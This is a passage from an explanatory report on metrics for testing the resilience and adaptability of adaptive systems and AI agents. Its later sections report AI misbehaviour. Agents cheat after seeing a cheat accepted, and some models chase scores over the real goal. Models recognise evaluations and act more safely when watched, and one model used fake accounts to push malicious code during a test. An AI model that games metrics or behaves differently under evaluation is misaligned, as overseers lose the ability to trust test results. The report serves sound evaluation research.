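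Burton and colleagues state that an antifragile system need not be resilient. A resilient system also need not be antifragile, since a system that always settles in one second has an antifragility of zero. Ranking systems by antifragility alone would put A above both B and the one-second system, which is much better.

The result can also depend on how the tester combines the measures. Suppose A's overshoot grows from 5% to 25% as its settling time falls from 10 seconds to 5. If each percentage point of overshoot counts as 0.1 seconds, A's combined score improves from 10.5 to 7.5. If each point counts as 0.5 seconds, the score worsens from 12.5 to 17.5. The tester should fix the weights before seeing the results.

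The seminar participants did not settle how steady the improvement has to be. The control theory group required resilience to rise without ever falling. The safety group allowed for setbacks, which seems more practical, because otherwise one unlucky shock would disqualify a system that was clearly learning. Participants also wanted each period to include enough disruptions for a statistical comparison. Five shocks are hardly enough for that, and comparing only the last two would show no improvement in A.

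Even a clear trend doesn't prove that A learned anything. The shocks might have become milder, or the building quieter. A tester can check by giving the fifth shock to a fresh copy of A that hasn't been through the other four. If the copy takes 10 seconds, experience probably made the difference, but if it takes 5, the last shock was easier.

A sixth shock of a different kind would show whether A has become more resilient in general or has only learned to deal with this kind. Another Dagstuhl group compared three ways to measure antifragility: quality over time, how far uncertainty spreads through a system before something deals with it, and the range of conditions the system can handle. It initially found that the three are interchangeable. That seems doubtful, since A improves on the first measure without any sign of improving on the third.

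### Keeping old skills

A system that adapts to new conditions may lose its ability to deal with old ones. The DARPA programme therefore used five measures, each with a threshold that a system had to exceed to count as a lifelong learner:

| Measure | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later performance on a task minus performance when first learned | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Performance on a task not yet learned, after learning another task ÷ before | 1 |
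| Backward transfer | Performance on a known task, after learning another task ÷ before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Performance relative to a system trained on that task alone | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | Level reached and experience needed, relative to the same single-task system | 1 |

For example, suppose a robot uses lifts successfully 80% of the time, then learns to use the loading bay, and its success rate with lifts drops to 72%. Backward transfer is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9, so learning the new skill has made the robot worse at the old one. If learning about lifts had raised the success rate of its first attempts at the loading bay from 20% to 30%, forward transfer would be 1.5. A rise from 1% to 10% would give a higher forward transfer of 10, even though the robot would still fail 90% of the time.

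Performance maintenance has a different weakness in that it can favor a system that learns nothing. Such a system has nothing to forget, so it scores zero, which is better than the score of a system that learns a great deal and forgets a little. Relative performance helps to identify such a system, which is a good reason to report the measures together.

Forgetting was the programme's most persistent problem. Of 18 configurations, 13 exceeded the threshold for forward transfer, but only three exceeded the one for performance maintenance. The overall count is less certain, because Baker and colleagues give it as 52 of 90 results in the text and 45 of 85 in a caption. Their table of significance tests also appears to contain an error. It gives a *p*-value below 0.000001 for one configuration's retention being above zero, although its average retention was −20.8.

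That configuration, called META-KFO, shows that a system that learns faster can also forget more. A team led by the University of Pennsylvania trained it and a slower learner to recognise household objects in simulated homes. META-KFO had a sample efficiency of 3.4, compared with 1.6 for the slower system, but the slower system forgot less, with a retention score of −0.4.

Protecting old knowledge less strongly may sometimes improve retention. A team at HRL Laboratories trained a system to drive in a simulator, repeating the tasks in short sessions. When the team cut the strength of one protective mechanism to a tenth, average retention rose from −2.7 to 0.3, although the evidence for this was borderline (*p* = 0.055). Relative performance also rose, from 1.6 to 2.1, but sample efficiency fell from 7.1 to 3.2. The team had predicted that strong protection would preserve half-learned skills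 and so interfere with later learning.

For resilience testing, the main gap in the set is a measure of recovery. Baker and colleagues tried to construct a measure of whether a system quickly regains a skill when an old task returns, but failed. A tester could start with settling time, counted from when the old task returns.

### Two deltas for AI agents

AlShikh, Sayed Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose a simple measure called the adaptability delta:

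adaptability delta = performance after a few examples − performance without examples.

In the white paper's example, an agent's score on financial forecasting rises from 60% to 85%, which gives a delta of 25 points. An agent that rises from 85% to 90% would get a delta of only 5, although it scores higher both before and after. Systems A and B showed the same problem. The white paper also presents scores for four types of agent, but these come from data generated using assumed averages and spreads, so they illustrate the formulas and are not evidence about real agents.

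Another limitation of the adaptability delta is that the tester supplies the examples. In use, an agent often has to discover that something has changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested whether agents can do this, using tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. A program examined successful solutions, found an assumption they relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and altered the computer so that the assumption no longer held. The program kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and a revised one worked. The agents received the original instructions, with no mention of the change.

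On one set of 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84% to 53%:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi and DeepSeek on the original tasks but scored about 12 points lower than both on the altered ones. Stronger models now exist, so the change in ranking matters more than the percentages. The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because the program kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

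The main difficulty was often responding to the change, not noticing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78% and Grok in only 47%. In MAPE-K terms, Grok monitored about as well as GPT-5.5 but analysed and planned less well. This comparison warrants some caution because a judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled these steps. When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, the agents recovered 72% of the lost performance on average.

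The study's own delta, the adaptation gap, is success on the original tasks minus success on the altered ones. Unlike the adaptability delta, the gap is better when it is smaller, so readers could easily confuse the two. The gap can also be misleading about training, as the results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, show. GRPO and ECHO are two training methods, and the last column is calculated from the others.

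| Training | Original | Altered | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |

Ordinary training with either method made the model less adaptable if adaptability is measured by the gap, but if it is measured by the share of success the model kept, GRPO left it unchanged and ECHO nearly doubled it. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, so a report should give the two success rates, not just their difference or ratio. The last row is encouraging on any measure, because practice with altered tasks more than doubled success on new altered tasks, with almost no loss of success on the original ones.

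These agents adapted within a single task, and the tests included only one change at a time. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) covers longer-term change by scoring agents on successive versions of their tools. A run succeeds if the agent makes all the required changes to a database. An agent that also deleted a customer's record would still pass, so the benchmark's success rate can't show whether adaptation has harmful side effects.

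### Adapting to the wrong signal

An adaptive system can respond quickly and consistently to a signal that doesn't reflect what its operators want, as Rainbow did after the database crash in the DCAS study. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem. They had learned from experience, and a metric that counted only accepted submissions could have recorded the change as an improvement.

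To detect this, the tester needs a measure of success that the system doesn't use to adapt. If the delivery fleet's controller works from the robots' own reports, the tester could count the parcels that recipients confirm. If reported deliveries rise while confirmed deliveries fall, the fleet is adapting to the wrong signal.

### Faults in the controller

The controller that manages adaptation can also fail. In *Robustness Evaluation of Controllers in Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues tested Rainbow on the Znn.com news site by corrupting the messages it received about response time. Each message contained a timestamp, the name of the variable and its value. They corrupted the messages in 32 ways, such as sending an empty message, removing the timestamp or giving a response time of −1. They applied each corruption while Rainbow was analysing, planning or executing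 an adaptation, for a total of 96 tests.

Half of the tests exposed a problem, and in all 48 of these Rainbow failed silently, recording a wrong value without warning. It never crashed or hung completely, and only a null message caused an unhandled error. The response time in Rainbow's model of the site became null if the corruption began during analysis, and stayed frozen at its last valid value if the corruption began during planning or execution.

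A frozen value could cause harm whether it was too low or too high. If it froze at half a second, Rainbow would not respond when readers waited ten seconds for a page. If it froze at ten seconds, Rainbow might keep adding servers or cutting content long after the site had recovered. Cámara and colleagues tested the controller separately from its effects on the site, so they did not measure how often either problem would occur.

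The 48 tests without a recorded problem are only partly reassuring. Rainbow checked that a timestamp was present but not whether it made sense, so it would presumably accept an old reading as a new one. The testers' list of corruptions also includes replacing the response time with 0 or 1, and neither is recorded as exposing a problem. A format check can't reject these values because they are valid, but they could still make a controller treat a slow site as fast. Comparing the reading with an independent measurement would be one way to catch them.

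The study covered one controller and one type of sensor, and it describes Rainbow as fairly robust overall. For antifragility, one Dagstuhl group suggested a "manager of the manager", a second controller that improves the first. The study's method would also suit this second controller, which would rely on measurements that testers could corrupt, such as settling time. If its record of settling times froze at five seconds, the record would not prompt it to step in as the real times grew.

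## Testing whether the metrics measure resilience

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property in its name, such as resilience. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on tests for language models, found that almost all of them had weaknesses in how they defined the thing being tested, chose tasks, scored results or drew conclusions. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

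### Five checks

There are no known true resilience scores to compare a metric with, so the evidence for construct validity has to be indirect. Much of it comes from four narrower checks: sensitivity, repeatability, agreement with other metrics and prediction of later failures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds a check of whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure. A score for the delivery fleet based only on recovery time would fail this check, because a fleet can also be resilient by losing little in the first place.

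To check sensitivity, the tester makes the fleet worse on purpose, for example by switching off rerouting, and sees whether the score falls. The tester should also change something irrelevant and see whether the score stays the same. The cooperative resilience score described earlier fails this check because a longer quiet period before the incident raises the score.

Repeatability compares real differences between systems with luck:

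repeatability = variance between fleets ÷ (variance between fleets + variance between runs).

If the fleets' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each fleet's score varies from run to run by the same amount, true differences between fleets account for 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 of the variance, and luck accounts for the other half. Averaging nine runs of each fleet divides the run-to-run variance by nine and raises the fraction to 0.9. But if the delivery counter also counts parcels that robots have dropped, more runs will make the score more consistent without correcting that error.

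A metric's ranking of systems should agree closely with the rankings from other resilience metrics, and less closely with those from metrics of other things, such as speed in calm conditions. The metric should also predict failure, so fleets that score badly should later fail more often. It should predict those failures better than a number that is easier to obtain, because otherwise the tester could use that number instead.

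### Metrics with the same name

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 language models ranked on 56 benchmarks, grouped by what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly in their rankings. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability. One measure of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

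Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, they may define the same word in different but valid ways. Strong agreement can also mislead, since some benchmarks agreed more when they shared a format than when they shared a subject. Resilience metrics probably have this problem too. Recovery time and lost area are calculated from the same performance curve, so an error in it could skew both in the same direction.

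Desai and colleagues also tested whether one underlying ability predicts a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities do. A tester could ask the same about faults. In the simplest version of their statistical model, the chance that a system survives a fault would be

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − θ)),

where θ is the system's resilience and *b* is the severity of the fault. The tester fits the model to most of the results and tries to predict the rest, first with one θ per system and then with separate values for, say, sensor faults and blocked corridors. If the separate values predict clearly better, a single resilience score is hiding something.

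Metrics of emergence and self-organisation can disagree by definition. When delivery robots spread evenly over four zones crowd equally into two of them, Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure, the fall in entropy, gives 1 bit of emergence. *Measuring Complexity in an Aquatic Ecosystem* (2013) defines emergence *E* as the entropy itself, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so here emergence *falls* from 1 to 0.5. Its measure of self-organisation is *S* = 1 − *E*, which rises from 0 to 0.5, and its measure of complexity is

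*C* = 4 × *E* × *S*,

which rises from 0 to 1, the highest possible value. The paper endorses the idea that adaptive systems need high complexity to cope with change. By that standard, the crowding has put the fleet in ideal condition.

*Leveraging Evolutionary Search to Discover Self-Adaptive and Self-Organizing Cellular Automata* (2014) measures self-organisation by comparing a system's performance with communication among its parts switched on and off. The system counts as self-organising only if communication improves performance. If the robots crowd together because of messages they send one another, and deliveries drop from 300 an hour to 250 as a result, the system does not count as self-organising. This measure is the most useful of the three for testing resilience because it at least reflects harm to performance, though "benefit of communication" would be a clearer name for it.

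### Comparing metrics on the same system

Competing metrics can be compared by running them on the same system. Birdsey, Szabo and Falkner (2017) did this for self-organisation and adaptability in *Identifying Self-Organization and Adaptability in Complex Adaptive Systems*. They wrote that nobody had yet studied the metrics' effectiveness under the same experimental settings. They built an observation tool into a modelling framework and applied a wide range of metrics to two models, the Game of Life and a hospital emergency department.

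It makes sense to test the metrics on both the Game of Life and an emergency department. In the Game of Life, anyone can see a recognisable pattern form on the grid, so the tester can check each metric against it. An emergency department is closer to the systems that engineers care about, but it is a harder test because people may disagree about when its staff and patients have organised themselves. A metric that works on the Game of Life therefore still has to be tested on the harder case.

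The University of Adelaide note *The best metrics for identifying self-organisation* lists five candidates that Birdsey planned to examine, including a metric based on interactions between agents, entropy measured at several scales, and a method that recognises group behaviour from limited information. According to the note, the best choice would probably depend on the system.

Seven years after the comparison, Szabo (2024), in *Complex Systems Modeling and Analysis*, still described a field working mostly on simple examples such as flocking birds. Many methods for detecting emergence need an expert to define the behaviour in advance or choose the variables, and some can handle only a few agents. These are serious limits for resilience testing, where the dangerous behaviour may be one no expert has thought of.

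One metric in Szabo's overview shows how repeatability can fail. The Dynamic Cluster Index looks for groups of variables that belong together:

index = integration within the group ÷ mutual information with the rest.

Integration is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Suppose two robots always make the same random choice between left and right. Their integration is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they share 0.1 bits with the rest of the fleet, the index is 1 / 0.1 = 10, and if they share 0.01 bits it is 100. A small error in estimating the shared information can therefore change the index tenfold. If they share nothing, the index is undefined, even though this is the clearest case of a separate group. Researchers also test the index for statistical significance against groups of the same size, which helps with chance results but not with the undefined case.

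### How to score a household robot

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) is one of the more complete attempts to build and check resilience metrics. The researchers tested ten methods, most of them using language models, for controlling household robots on 400 simulated tasks such as fetching and moving objects. They disturbed the robots' surroundings and altered the wording of their instructions. They measured three of Woods's four concepts: rebound, robustness (which they call stability) and graceful extensibility. They left the fourth, sustained adaptability, for longer studies.

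**Recovery cost** measures the extra work a robot does to get back on course:

1. Find the recovery window. It opens when the robot departs from the normal course for that stage of the task and closes when the robot returns to acceptable execution.
2. Measure the excess at each step in planning effort, physical effort and "state debt" (lost progress and added risk). If planning normally takes 2 seconds and now takes 5, the excess is (5 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5. Anything below normal counts as zero.
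3. Rescale each kind of excess by how much it varies in normal runs, then combine the three into one intensity. For rescaled values of 5, 1 and 1, the intensity is √((25 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3) = 3.
4. Multiply each step's intensity by the step's length relative to normal, add up the results, and divide by the work that remained when the trouble began.

If the window has eight steps, and each step is 1.5 times the normal length and has an intensity of 3, the sum is 36. With four units of work remaining, the recovery cost is 9.

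The division makes some sense, because a long detour is worse in a short job. But if the same detour happens with only one unit of work left, the result is 36. A robot disturbed late in its job therefore scores worse than one disturbed early, so comparing robots fairly requires disturbing them all at the same stage.

**Stability** measures how much a small change, such as rewording an instruction, unsettles the robot. An AI judge rates the robot's steps for progress, sensible action and efficiency. A neural network learns from these ratings to estimate how well the rest of the task is likely to go, and sudden jumps in its estimate are signs of erratic progress. The researchers turn these jumps into a fluctuation score for each run and calculate

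β = largest value of |fluctuation after the change − fluctuation before| ÷ size of the change.

A lower β is better. If rewording "put the cup on the table" raises the fluctuation from 1.0 to 1.3, and the change has size 1, this pair of runs gives a value of 0.3. Because β is the largest such value, testing more rewordings can raise it but never lower it, so every robot should be tested with the same number of rewordings. A robot that ignores all instructions and stands still would probably score zero, the best possible β.

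**Stress capacity** is the highest level of stress, from 0 to 1, at which a robot still meets a set of minimum requirements. The researchers divide each result by its limit, or the limit by the result where lower is better, so a ratio below 1 means that the robot has missed the requirement. To stop good runs from hiding bad ones, they take each result from the poor end of the range across runs. They then average the lowest few ratios and subtract 1 to get a margin. Here is an invented example:

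| | Result | Limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.72 | at least 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Task conditions met | 0.55 | at least 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Recovery cost | 50 | at most 40 | 0.80 |
| Instability | 0.32 | at most 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Safety violations | 1.6 | at most 2.0 | 1.25 |

The two lowest ratios average 0.95, so the margin is −0.05 and the robot fails at this level of stress. Its stress capacity is the highest level at which the margin is zero or more.

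### Ten methods compared

| Method | Success | Recovery cost | Instability (β) | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
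| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CLARE | 28.4% | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times CoPAL's, a difference that success rate alone doesn't show. The gap is far larger than the margins of error, which are about 5 for Reflexion and 1 for CoPAL.

A different method leads on each measure. Surprisingly, the plain baseline beats Reflexion on all three resilience measures, and its success rate is only 3.3 points lower, which is within the margin of error.

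The researchers then used the metrics to guide three repairs. For recovery, they gave the planner hints based on what had just gone wrong. For stability, they gave it a running record of finished and unfinished subtasks. For extensibility, they added a monitor that detects when a robot is waiting or repeating itself and instructs it to do something productive or stop.

| Target of the repair | Recovery cost | Instability per step | Overall instability (β) | Completion |
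|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 59.1 → 33.7 | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.683 → 0.687 | 88.7% → 81.9% |
| Stability | 51.0 → 43.0 | 0.32 → 0.26 | 0.679 → 0.677 | 90.3% → 75.0% |
| Extensibility | 36.7 → 99.6 | 1.46 → 0.72 | 0.692 → 0.637 | 83.3% → 91.7% |

Improving extensibility raised recovery cost by 171%. The researchers conclude that the aspects of resilience trade off against one another, so developers should choose a balance that suits the robot's use. That fits the last row, where robots that would have stalled kept working but had a higher recovery cost.

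The middle row fits less well. The stability repair lowered β, the study's main measure of stability, by only 0.2%, while the extensibility repair lowered it by 8%. Instability per step also fell most with the extensibility repair. If developers are to use β to decide what to fix, the repair designed to improve it should have the largest effect on it.

### Does the study pass its own checks?

The metrics respond to disturbances. Average recovery cost rose from 11.6 in undisturbed runs to 36.3 in disturbed ones (*p* < 0.001). This is mainly evidence of sensitivity, since a count of the robot's steps might well have risen too, but the study presents it as evidence of construct validity, meaning that the metrics measure resilience.

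There is better evidence that the three metrics measure different things. A rank correlation is 1 if two metrics rank the methods in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the ten methods, the correlation is −0.01 between recovery cost and instability, 0.03 between recovery cost and stress capacity, and 0.15 between instability and stress capacity. Ten methods are too few for precise estimates, since even a correlation of 0.6 could be chance. Still, these results do not suggest that the metrics duplicate one another, which supports reporting them separately. The results also do not support the idea that all three reflect a single property called resilience.

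These low correlations across the ten methods suggest that the metrics don't agree automatically, even though the margin behind stress capacity already includes recovery cost and instability. That overlap matters more for another result. The study reports that as stress increased, the margin fell and recovery cost rose, with a correlation of 0.82. Its introduction describes the same figure as the correlation between recovery cost and the intensity of the disturbance. If that is correct, the figure is a useful sign of sensitivity. If it instead describes the link between recovery cost and the margin, the correlation is partly built in, because a higher recovery cost can lower the margin by arithmetic alone.

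The overlap also makes the extensibility repair harder to judge. Completion rose, but the researchers don't report stress capacity before and after the repair, only that the formal assessment went from "incomplete" to "complete". Recovery cost nearly tripled, and since the study's formula lowers stress capacity as recovery cost rises, the repair might have made extensibility worse.

The thresholds are fixed inputs, apparently chosen by the researchers, and a small change to them can reverse a result. In the invented example, raising the limit on recovery cost from 40 to 50 raises that ratio from 0.80 to 1.00 and the margin from −0.05 to +0.05, so the robot passes. Averaging the lowest three ratios instead of two also lets it pass, with a margin of +0.03, even though its recovery cost is still 25% over the limit. Averaging could also hide safety violations. This makes CycleVLA's stress capacity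 of 0.72 hard to interpret. It is among the higher values, yet the method completes only 22% of its tasks. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing results for several sets of thresholds and treating safety as a separate requirement.

Stress capacity can also mislead because it depends only on the highest level a robot passes. A robot that fails at 0.4 and passes at 0.8 gets a capacity of 0.8. Such reversals can't be ruled out, since adding a crash on the Znn.com news site improved one strategy's chance of recovery. It would be safer to use the highest level below which the robot never fails.

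The AI judge supplies part of the signal for stability and therefore also for the margin. Its errors would matter less if they were random than if it systematically preferred one style of planning, because then it would favour the methods that plan that way. The usual check is to have people rate a sample of the same steps and calculate how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

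Suppose the judge and a person each call 90% of steps sensible and agree on 91% of all steps. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Another good check is whether the methods keep the same ranking under a different judge.

ReAct has the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but succeeds only 38.5% of the time. A robot that gives up quickly does little extra work. Counting only successful runs doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose the recovery cost is 5 for each of 40 easy tasks and 50 for each of 20 hard ones. Robot A succeeds only at the easy tasks, so its average is 5. Robot B succeeds at all 60, so its average is (40 × 5 + 20 × 50) ÷ 60 = 20. B looks four times worse, although it matches A on every task that A can do. Comparing recovery costs only on tasks where both robots succeed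 would remove the distortion. The comparison between Reflexion and CoPAL is less open to this objection because their success rates are so close, although they may succeed at different tasks.

Repeatability is the least certain part. The "baseline" method has a recovery cost of 25.0 in the main comparison, but the baselines for the three repairs range from 36.7 to 59.1, with no explanation of the difference. The table of repairs also has no error margins. In its first two rows, the average lengths of the recovery windows are 3.13, 2.38, 2.63 and 3.00 steps. These are all multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimal places, which is consistent with averages over as few as eight runs. If the samples were that small, one bad run could have produced some of the trade-offs.

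The researchers also argue that resilience depends on the whole system and not just on the size of its language model, because the pattern of scores stayed similar with three different models. But these models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so comparing them can hardly show the effect of size.

The metrics' predictive power remains untested, and the researchers leave the move from simulation to physical robots to future work. A simple first test would be to run Reflexion and CoPAL in new simulated homes with half the usual battery charge. If recovery cost measures wasted effort, Reflexion should fail much more often than CoPAL, although their success rates were equal before. If they still succeed equally often, the difference in recovery cost may not matter to the robot's owner.

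### When the metric becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose developers test 100 versions of a fleet's software and keep the one with the best resilience score. If true differences and luck each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will score about 18 points above average, but only about 9 of those points will reflect better resilience. The other 9 come from luck and will disappear when the developers retest the winner. The more versions they try, the more luck inflates the winning score.

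Retesting doesn't help if the system improves its score without becoming more resilient. A robot can lower its recovery cost by abandoning difficult tasks. In the household study, the repair aimed at recovery cut recovery cost by 43%, but completion fell by 6.8 points. The researchers weren't trying to game the metric, and some users might accept the trade, but a developer who looked only at recovery cost would have missed the drop in completion.

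Models differ greatly in how readily they exploit a score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan tested how often models pursued a score instead of the actual goal. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A resilience metric that is fairly trustworthy for one agent could therefore be nearly useless for another, so testers have to repeat the validity checks when the model changes.

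A more general reason for caution, from complexity science, is that adaptive systems respond to attempts to control them. Widening a congested road, for example, may attract new drivers until the road is as full as before. A metric can cause a similar response in a fleet. Suppose the operator wants fast recovery and scores each zone's controller on how quickly it clears its own corridors. Each controller can raise its score by pushing robots into the next zone. All the zone scores can then improve while deliveries fall, because each controller is optimizing for its own zone rather than for the whole fleet.

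A large system often doesn't behave like a bigger version of a small one, so a metric that predicted failures well for ten robots may miss jams that appear only with a thousand. Gradually tightening a test can also backfire, much as low doses of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria. If each new version of a metric is only slightly harder to game than the last, a learning system may find a way around each one. That would be a reason to use the strictest measure from the start.

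Critics of this reasoning reasonably object that "feedback loops" can be used to explain any failure, and that calling a system complex because it is hard to control doesn't prove that it is uncontrollable. The examples also tend to describe a single attempt at control. A city that widens one road and sees it fill up can use that result when planning the next, and testers can revise a metric after seeing how a system responds to it. Systems with feedback can still be analyzed. Epidemiologists model the spread of disease, including its feedback, by breaking it into simple interactions and calculating the results step by step.

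The critics are right that measurement is still possible, but one successful validation holds only for a limited time. The most practical response is to keep at least one measure that the system cannot manipulate, such as the confirmed deliveries suggested earlier, and to compare it regularly with the target metric. Starting with the strictest measure seems right for judging a finished system but less so for training one, because a learner that always fails cannot tell which attempts were better.

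### Agents that suspect a test

An agent run by a language model may well consider whether it is being tested, which a conventional controller such as Rainbow does not do. The UK's AI Security Institute published findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

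An agent can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour. But the figure leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose an agent mishandles a fault in 10 of 1,000 test runs, a failure rate of 1%. If it suspected a test in 960 runs and handled the fault correctly in all of them, the 10 failures came from the other 40 runs, a rate of 25%. The failure rate in ordinary use could then be anywhere from about 1% to 25%, depending on how much the suspicion changed the agent's behaviour.

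Counting how often an agent mentions a test isn't a reliable way to measure how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's audits give little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

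That objection is also right for resilience testing, because an agent's awareness of a test does no harm if the agent would have acted the same way anyway. The lack of an estimate has already led to a disagreement. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code during an AISI test, and newer models then behaved better in the same situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did so because they were better trained or because they recognized the test.

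Comparing runs in which an agent suspected a test with runs in which it didn't can't show whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, because scenarios that look artificial may also be easier or harder. Changing the agent's awareness directly gives better evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In those experiments, at least, ordinary tests made the models look safer than they were.

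Test awareness may not have the same effect on resilience. An agent that suspects a test might check its tools more carefully and recover from faults more often, or it might treat a failed tool as part of the test and stop looking for a real repair. Testers could measure the effect by giving the same fault to two sets of copies of an agent, suppressing test awareness in one set, and comparing their recovery rates. Testers without access to the model's internals can instead make the faults less conspicuous. An agent is more likely to suspect a test when a dozen tools break in ten minutes than when one database runs slowly on an ordinary working day. Operators can inject a fault that small into a live service, but they still have to simulate the severe faults, which matter most for resilience, and the agent may recognise the simulation.

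## Setting pass and fail criteria

Even a good resilience metric does not set a passing score. An acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding which test results are good enough for people to use the system. "Resilient to blocked corridors" is too vague to be a criterion for the delivery fleet, because two careful testers could watch the same trials and disagree about whether the fleet had passed.

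### What a criterion has to fix

Suppose the robots carry blood samples around a hospital. A usable criterion might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Function, and for whom | Every ward's urgent samples reach the laboratory within 20 minutes |
| Disturbances | One or two corridors close without warning for up to half an hour |
| System boundary | The robots, their controller and the one dispatcher on duty |
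| Time | Normal service returns within ten minutes and lasts at least an hour |
| Cost to others | No robot blocks a fire exit, and no porter has to carry samples |
| Required reliability | The fleet manages all of this in at least 99% of closures |

The word "every" in the first row matters because a fleet can perform well overall while one area gets no service. A fleet that normally makes 300 deliveries an hour and makes 290 during a closure has kept 97% of its performance. But if the missing ten were all of one distant ward's deliveries, that ward has lost its whole service. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, warn that a system can fail catastrophically for one group of people without the organisation responsible noticing.

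They also point out that the system boundary is a choice and can reflect the bias of whoever draws it. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much can depend on that choice. An automated test car operated by Uber hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software classified the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of the pedestrian's path each time. It detected an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The designers had suppressed braking in such cases to prevent false alarms, assuming that an attentive operator would take over, but the operator was looking at a phone.

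A test of the software alone could have counted the suppressed braking as a success, since it prevented needless stops. If the test boundary includes the operator, the tester also has to find out how often operators look away, and if it includes the company, how well managers supervise them. The harm fell on the pedestrian, who belonged to none of these groups. McDermid and colleagues call this risk transference.

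Burton and McDermid's article also shows how two sensible sets of rules can leave a gap between them. On Britain's smart motorways, a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave it. The regulations for automated lane keeping that the article examined did not address these signs or require cars to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore have met the regulations and still continued along a closed lane.

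### When resilience is unwelcome

A harmful state can also be resilient. Gridlock that outlasts the closure that caused it has its own basin of attraction, and a tester could measure how quickly the fleet falls back into it after someone frees a few robots. The cheating in Vaid's experiments was robust in the ordinary sense, since it usually persisted despite a warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

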